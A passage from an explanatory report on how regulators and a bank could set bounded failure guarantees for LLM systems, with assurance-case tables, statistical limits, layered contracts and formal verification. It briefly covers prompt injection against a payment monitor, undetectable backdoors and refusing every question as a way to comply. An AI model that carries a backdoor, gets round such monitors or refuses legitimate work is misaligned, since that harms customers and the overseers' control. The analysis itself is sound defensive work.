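Independence between errors is a bigger difference. Suppose 10,000 patients have an unusual form of a disease, and 100 doctors treat 100 of them each. Each doctor has a 1% chance of holding a particular mistaken belief about the treatment. On average, one doctor is mistaken and 100 patients get the wrong treatment. If the doctors' beliefs are independent, the chance that more than ten of them are mistaken is below one in 100 million.

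Now suppose that copies of one model treat all the patients, and the model has a 1% chance of having learned the mistake. The average is still 100 patients, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the wrong treatment and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do.

Real doctors are not fully independent, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Under the formula for grouped tests, 100 doctors whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are roughly equivalent to nine independent doctors. A hundred copies of a model with a fixed blind spot are equivalent to one. Random sampling makes the copies more independent only for errors that occur on some runs and not others. For example, a model that suggests the wrong drug 5% of the time will make that error independently across patients, as careless doctors would.

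Disagreement also helps hospitals find mistakes. A doctor who takes over a colleague's patient may question the treatment, whereas a second copy of the model is likely to approve it.

Identical copies have advantages. A test of one copy is evidence about all copies of the same version under the same settings, so 2,995 cases without a failure support a 0.1% limit on the failure rate for every hospital with a similar mix of patients. Testing 100 doctors individually to that standard would take 299,500 cases. Once the developer has corrected a fault, it can update every copy, which is far quicker than retraining a profession. But the update can also introduce a new fault in every copy, so the new version needs to be tested again.

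A competency assessment can therefore estimate a model's average error rate better than a doctor's, but it is much less informative about the worst case. A pass mark acceptable for a doctor who treats 2,000 patients a year may be too low for a model that advises two million. Doctors also have a reason to be careful that a model lacks, because they can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. Those incentives have to act on the model's maker and the hospital instead.

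### Aviation and nuclear power

The FAA rejects this kind of comparison. One of the principles in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is to avoid personifying AI, and the roadmap treats AI as a tool for which people are responsible. It distinguishes learned AI, whose weights stay fixed in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and recommends starting with uses where failure would do little harm.

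Neither the FAA nor its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), appears to have approved an LLM for an aircraft function whose failure could be catastrophic. Testing cannot demonstrate the failure rate required of such a function. The usual alternative, evidence of disciplined development, requires engineers to trace software to written requirements. They can do this for the code that runs an LLM but not for the model's billions of weights.

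EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closer to a bounded guarantee than anything from the bank regulators. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as part of a team. Developers have to define a system's operating conditions, show that the training data represent those conditions and provide quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises to new data. This is feasible for a camera system that recognises runways in specified weather, but much harder for an LLM that accepts any text, because nobody can define the full range of its inputs.

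The US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. Like the FDA, they consider the consequences of failure and the degree of autonomy. None of them is known to have accepted an LLM in a reactor's protection system.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for two kinds of evidence when software performs a safety function, and a language model in that role would need both. The first is production excellence, meaning the developers followed good practice at every stage. The second is independent confidence-building, in which people outside the development team analyse and test the finished product, possibly with statistical tests.

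A reactor operator can usually claim no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system, however good its test results are. If the reactor needs more protection, the operator adds a second system that uses different technology and may contain no software. The technology has to differ because copies of a program share their faults, which is also the weakness in the clinician analogy. Regulators would therefore give almost no credit for a second copy of an LLM.

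### Residual risk and updates

The table shows who has to answer for the failures that remain, and what happens when a system changes.

| Sector | What regulators ask for in place of a limit on LLM failures | Who carries the residual risk | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banking | Controls in proportion to the consequences, which examiners assess | The bank, including for its suppliers' work | The bank may reassess after a material change |
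| UK banking | Validation and governance of models | The bank, with a named senior manager accountable | The bank validates material changes |
| US medical devices | Evidence that benefits outweigh risks, device by device | The manufacturer for the device, clinicians for treatment decisions | Significant changes need FDA review, unless an approved plan covers them |
| Aviation | No substitute in critical functions, where the numerical targets still apply | The manufacturer and the airline | Changes to an approved design need approval |
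| Nuclear power | No substitute in critical functions, where a safety case must support the claimed reliability | The plant's licence holder | The licence holder justifies each change according to its safety significance |

"Carries the risk" here means "is legally responsible". The harm itself falls on customers, patients and passengers, who may never learn that an LLM was involved.

Medicine has the most developed rules for updating approved products. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. It can then make those changes without a new submission. For a device that suggests doses, the plan could allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on new hospital records only if that version makes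 no errors in 2,995 fresh cases. The manufacturer would commit to a numerical limit before seeing the results.

The plan works less well for a device that runs on another company's model, because the manufacturer can describe its own retraining in advance but not changes that the model's developer has yet to announce.

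## What a regulator or security officer could require

In a change control plan, a device maker commits to criteria for acceptable test results before anyone has seen the results. A bank regulator, or a bank's own security officer, could get a similar commitment for an LLM by requiring an assurance case. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

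### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "no more than 0.1% of conversations about fees show a wrong fee". The evidence might be a random sample of 2,995 conversations without an error. The argument is the reason this evidence supports the claim, in this case that the sample resembles the questions customers will ask. A defeater is anything that would invalidate the argument. For example, if the bank opened the assistant to small businesses, whose fees are more complicated, the test results would still be accurate but would no longer support the claim.

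*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) sketches two assurance cases, one for tasks in computer code and one for ordinary language. In the coding case, the evidence that the system withstands attacks includes tests that translated code still does the same job. The researchers also record a defeater, namely that attackers may find complicated cases the guardrails do not cover. Neither sketch contains measured failure rates, so they show the form of an argument but not how strong it can be. The researchers realistically assume that some attacks will succeed, and judge a case by how well the system copes when they do.

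### A case for the bank's assistant

The bank's overall claim could be that the assistant is acceptable for answering retail customers' questions about fees and preparing payments to payees those customers have approved. The bank would divide this into a separate claim for each failure class. Amer and colleagues recommend distinguishing proved guarantees from measured reliability and untested expectations, and the table's labels draw a similar distinction. "Enforced" means that ordinary software prevents the failure, "measured" means that a sample supports a limit on the failure rate, and "expected" means that the bank has reasons to believe the claim but cannot put a limit on that rate.

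| Failure class | Claim | Label | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Payments go only to approved payees and stay within £200 a day per account and £50,000 a day overall | Enforced | Review of the action monitor's code, tests at each limit, network settings | A route around the monitor, or a way for the model to approve payees |
| Hallucination | Every fee shown is an entry in the current price list | Enforced | Review of the software that copies entries from the list | An out-of-date list |
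| Hallucination | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of conversations about fees show the wrong entry | Measured | 2,995 random conversations without an error | New kinds of question, or reviewers who miss errors |
| Non-determinism | With 95% confidence, the bank can reproduce at least 99% of logged answers exactly | Measured | 299 random logged conversations that all replay identically | New hardware or serving software |
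| Non-determinism | No changed version reaches customers before it passes the required tests | Enforced | Release software that checks the test results | A supplier that changes the model without notice |
| Data poisoning | Every passage from the document store comes from a document that two employees approved | Enforced | Digital signatures and access records | A stolen signing key |
| Data poisoning | The model contains no backdoor | Expected | The supplier's attestation and provenance records | A newly discovered trigger |

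A bank that rents a model may be unable to replay conversations. It would then have to drop any claim that it can, and rely on its logs to show what the assistant told each customer.

The claim about backdoors is the weakest, and the enforced claims only partly make up for it. The caps limit how much money a backdoor could move, but nothing in the table limits the disclosure of account details. The bank can reduce this risk by adding an enforced claim that the assistant can read only the logged-in customer's records. It may find other gaps later, because nobody can prove that a list of possible failures is complete. The step from the separate claims to the overall claim is therefore also only expected.

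### Keeping the case up to date

A case that exists only as a document can go out of date as soon as someone edits the system prompt. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026), Xiaofei Zhao (not the Zhao who wrote the billing example) proposes storing each claim as a record that software can read. The record contains the property, the measure, the result, the test conditions and a cryptographic hash of the model or dataset, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Release software reads the records and blocks any version that does not meet the organisation's policy. Xiaofei Zhao built a prototype and applied it to a system with retrieval.

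With such records, a new model file would have a new hash, so the old test results would no longer match it. A bank that rents its model would have to record the supplier's version name instead of a hash.

A claim can also change as it passes from one component to another. For example, someone might confirm that a dataset contains no personal information. After a developer trains a model on that dataset, Xiaofei Zhao's framework replaces this yes-or-no claim with a measure of how well the model resists attempts to find out whether particular records were in its training data.

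### Adding up the bank's limits

Managers will want a single figure for the whole assistant. Suppose separate tests show that wrong fees, wrong dates and mishandled fraud reports each affect at most 0.1% of conversations. In the worst case these failures never coincide, so at most 0.3% of conversations contain at least one of them. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the limit would be 0.2997%, and if they always coincided, it would be 0.1%.

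A single failure is enough to spoil a conversation, so a given number of failures spoils fewer conversations when shared causes make them occur together. Shared causes have the opposite effect on stacked guardrails, where they make it more likely that all the guardrails fail at once.

The bank can add the limits only if they use the same unit. If 40% of conversations are about fees, a limit of 0.1% on those conversations is equivalent to 0.04% of all conversations. The chances that the limits are wrong also add up. If the bank has 95% confidence in each of three limits, it has at least 85% confidence that all three are correct. To raise that to 95%, it needs 4,093 conversations without a failure for each limit, instead of 2,995.

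Checking every sampled conversation for all three failures is more efficient. If 2,995 random conversations contain none of them, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that the combined failure rate is at most 0.1%. The worst-case sum is for evidence from different tests or suppliers.

A buyer should also check the rule a supplier uses to combine results. In one of Xiaofei Zhao's examples, two image classifiers with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the "conservative" rule gives the pair a score of 0.6. If the pair succeeds only when both classifiers do, its robustness could be as low as 0.4.

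The bank's total also has to state that it excludes deliberate attacks and hidden triggers.

### Layered contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a more systematic way to combine limits in their May 2026 position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Each layer of the system has a contract that states its assumptions and what it guarantees, with a given probability, when those assumptions hold. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

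Their example is a care robot that an LLM directs to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules before the robot observes its surroundings. The second checks whether the robot is allowed to act in the situation it finds, and blocks one visit because a clinical procedure is under way in that room. The third monitors the robot's movements and stops it when a resident enters the corridor.

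Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can cover all this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Their argument for exactly three layers suits robots best, but a bank can use the idea by checking first whether a customer may request a payment, then whether the payee is on the approved list, and finally, as the payment goes out, whether the amount is within the remaining allowance.

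If the three layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the worst-case sum is

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

Three layers that each hold with probability 0.999 therefore all hold with probability at least 0.997. The chain rule gives the exact value:

probability that all three hold = P(first) · P(second, given first) · P(third, given first and second)

The second factor covers only plans that the first layer handled correctly, which may be easier for the next layer. For the robot, the paper uses illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. Adding the failure probabilities and subtracting the total from 1 gives a worst-case success probability of 0.77. If good plans from the first layer raise the later probabilities to 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.857. None of these figures comes from measurements on a real robot.

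The paper also gives a formula that adds back the probability that two layers fail together. The result is an upper bound, though the paper presents it as a lower bound. In the robot example, the formula gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same figures gives 0.826. A bank should use the worst-case sum, or the chain rule if it can measure each factor.

Measuring those factors is the main open problem. Each step an agent takes depends on the earlier ones, so a run of 100 steps does not provide 100 independent tests. A bank can partly avoid this by counting whole conversations instead of steps, as long as the conversations are independent. The uncertainty in the estimates also grows with each layer. If someone replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same, but the probabilities must be estimated again with new tests.

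Drift after deployment is another problem, because customers' requests change and the model may produce plans that nobody saw in testing. Bensalem and colleagues suggest contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually as conditions move away from the assumptions. This requires a way to measure the distance between two behaviours, which engineers have for speed and position but not for the meaning of a text. The proposal also covers only single agents, so it does not address one agent misleading another. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates that anyone can use yet.

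### A requirement that a supplier can meet

The bank can turn the claims in its assurance case into requirements for suppliers and its own staff. A usable requirement includes the six parts of a bounded failure guarantee, plus a monitoring trigger, a fallback and a named owner of the residual risk.

| Part | Wrong fees | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Failure event | A conversation shows a fee that does not apply to the customer's account | A payment goes to an unapproved payee or exceeds a cap |
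| Limit | 0.1% of conversations about fees | Zero |
| Confidence | 95%, from a random sample that staff check | Not statistical; depends on review and testing of the monitor |
| Operational profile | Retail customers' questions from the past three months | Any customer and any text |
| Adversary | None | Anyone who can write text that the model reads, but cannot change the monitor or approve payees |
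| Version | Dated releases of the model, prompt, search software and price list | Dated release of the monitor and its settings |
| Monitoring trigger | Seven or more errors in a monthly sample of 3,000 | One breach |
| Fallback | Show the price list and pass questions to staff | Switch off the payment tool and direct customers to the bank's app |
| Owner of residual risk | The head of retail banking, by name | The head of payments, by name |

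The trigger of seven errors is a compromise. If the true error rate is exactly 0.1%, the bank will see seven or more errors in about 3% of months. At 0.2% it will see them in about 39% of months, and at 0.5% in about 99%. A month with fewer than seven errors does not prove the rate is within the limit, so the bank still needs the stricter test before each release.

The owner needs the power to use the fallback without asking anyone else first.

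A rule such as "the system must never hallucinate" contains almost none of these parts. It does not define whether a true but unsupported answer counts as a failure, and no finite test could show compliance. A supplier that signs it either is making a promise it cannot support or plans to dispute the definition later. The rule also does not specify what the bank should do after the first wrong answer.

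The easiest way to comply would be to refuse every question. Amer and colleagues argue that refusals can themselves cause harm, for example by withholding a warning or a remedy. Momcilovic and colleagues mention someone giving first aid who asks for resuscitation instructions and is refused, and they leave open whether that counts as a failure. A hospital should decide whether it does before buying a system. The bank could also require the assistant to answer at least 90% of the fee questions it is supposed to handle.

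A regulator could require all nine parts for every important use. It could let each organisation choose its own limit where mistakes are easy to correct, and set the limit itself where they could cause severe or irreversible harm.

### No numerical limit, no deployment

A stricter regulator could ban any system that has no established bound on its failures. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Society could then decide how many accidents of each severity it will tolerate per year.

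Without a numerical limit on a system's failures, a bank cannot weigh the risk against the benefit, and the customers who would bear the losses never see the risk. Banning systems that lack such limits would also reward suppliers who design systems with limits they can prove or measure. If regulators accept systems without limits, those suppliers have to compete with cheaper products from companies that skip this work.

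Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to better engineering theory, so the example supports research into how systems fail more directly than it supports a ban.

A ban could keep out an assistant that makes fewer mistakes than the call centre it would replace. Defenders of the ban can answer that measuring an ordinary error rate is practical, since checking the 0.1% limit on wrong fees takes about 250 hours of review. The ban would mainly stop uses where the harm comes from attackers or very rare events, and the lack of a limit is more serious in those cases.

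### Competence and supervision

New doctors and financial advisers can work under supervision without first showing that their failure rate is bounded. The FDA's idea of a competency assessment applies similar reasoning to medical devices. Its supporters can point out that refusing a useful system also harms people, especially patients who would otherwise wait months for a doctor.

Supervision can also catch harms that nobody thought to write into a requirement. A loan can satisfy every written rule and still be wrong for a customer who is about to lose her job, and an experienced adviser may notice this. Amer and colleagues similarly warn that complying with a policy does not make a system safe, because the policy itself may be flawed. They accept that people can responsibly delegate a lot to a system if they understand the grounds for relying on it, its scope and when to reconsider.

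Supervisors may stop paying attention, as people may when they routinely approve payments. Amer and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and others in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. These are self-reports and do not prove that the workers' judgement got worse.

The bank can measure its reviewers' alertness by planting known errors among the answers they check. If the reviewers catch all 59 planted errors, and these are as hard to spot as real ones, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that they miss at most 5% of errors. If the bank also has 95% confidence that the assistant makes errors in at most 1% of answers, it can claim with at least 90% confidence that at most 0.05% of answers contain an error that the reviewers miss.

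### Proof against a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger evidence than testing can provide. Their 2024 proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can check the system or its outputs.

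The bank's payment caps are a small example. The world model covers accounts, payees and the route payments take, and the specification is the set of caps. The world model does not have to predict what customers will do, because the proof can cover every possible request. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest taking this approach to human behaviour in general, by proving that the specification holds for a whole set of possible behaviours.

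A specification for advice is much harder to write, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule that the system must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a model.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

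(1 − ε)ⁿ

With a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 99.9%. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is only 37%, so even a flawless proof guarantees little if the model is slightly unreliable.

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is relevant to very powerful systems, but a bank's assistant can give harmful advice without an accurate plan. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but stating the assumptions does not make them accurate enough.

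Progress since 2024 has been greatest where the specification is easiest to write. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a programme that was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. Ammann, who directs the programme and co-wrote the 2024 proposal, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

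ARIA also moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Its *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the original technical area as cancelled. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have selected no team for the machine-learning phase, because he expected AI companies to develop many of the required capabilities soon anyway. The programme ends in 2027, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

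Ammann expects that, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions that people have to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that software translating rules from ordinary language into formal specifications usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof may be valid for the wrong rule. It also found that only runtime monitoring, which includes action monitors, had demonstrated use in production, and that the guarantees from this monitoring cover one or a few steps. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes reliable world models as still challenging to build.

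### Where the three views part

Supporters of all three views could accept the bank's payment caps, which set a numerical limit, leave payee approval to people and are simple enough to prove correct. They would disagree about an assistant that advises customers on loans, because no trusted record shows which loan suits which customer.

Someone who insists on a numerical limit would keep the assistant away from customers until the bank had defined unsuitable advice and measured how often the assistant gives it. A supporter of supervision would let the assistant draft advice for a qualified adviser to approve. A supporter of formal proof would narrow the task to one the bank can specify, with rules such as never recommending a loan whose repayments exceed a fixed share of the customer's income. The bank can enforce that rule, but a loan that meets it can still be unsuitable.

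They disagree partly about facts. If advisers catch nearly all of the assistant's bad advice even after months of routine work, supervision is enough for many uses. Planting errors in the advice can test whether they do. If the harms that matter are too hard to define, neither a numerical limit nor a proof will cover them. The rest of the disagreement is about whether the consequences of uncertainty should fall on people who could have benefited from a banned system or on those whom supervisors fail to protect when it is used.

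### Paperwork and independent challenge

An assurance case can support any of these policies, but people can also write one to justify a decision they have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. A bank that has announced a launch date for its assistant would also be tempted to treat the assurance case as a formality.

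Numbers do not prevent this. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments often undermine the assessment of assurance cases, and that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. The bank's team could leave difficult questions out of the sample, count a wrong fee as a "partial answer", or list defeaters that are easy to dismiss.

The paper recommends recording the reasoning behind each defeater, including its severity, its assumptions and especially the reason for dismissing it. Suppose a reviewer objects that the software judging the assistant's answers uses the same price list as the assistant, and the team dismisses the objection because staff check the list every day. With that reason on record, an auditor can ask for evidence of the daily checks and may find that staff have stopped doing them.

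The search for defeaters works best if the people doing it do not answer to those who want to launch. A regulator could require the bank to fix its limits before testing, let outside reviewers choose some of the tests, and give someone other than the product team the power to stop a release. Independent reviewers can still share the product team's blind spots or depend on the supplier for information. The regulator can also ask which releases the reviewers have delayed or changed. If there are none after several years, the products may have been exceptionally good or the reviews may have had little effect.
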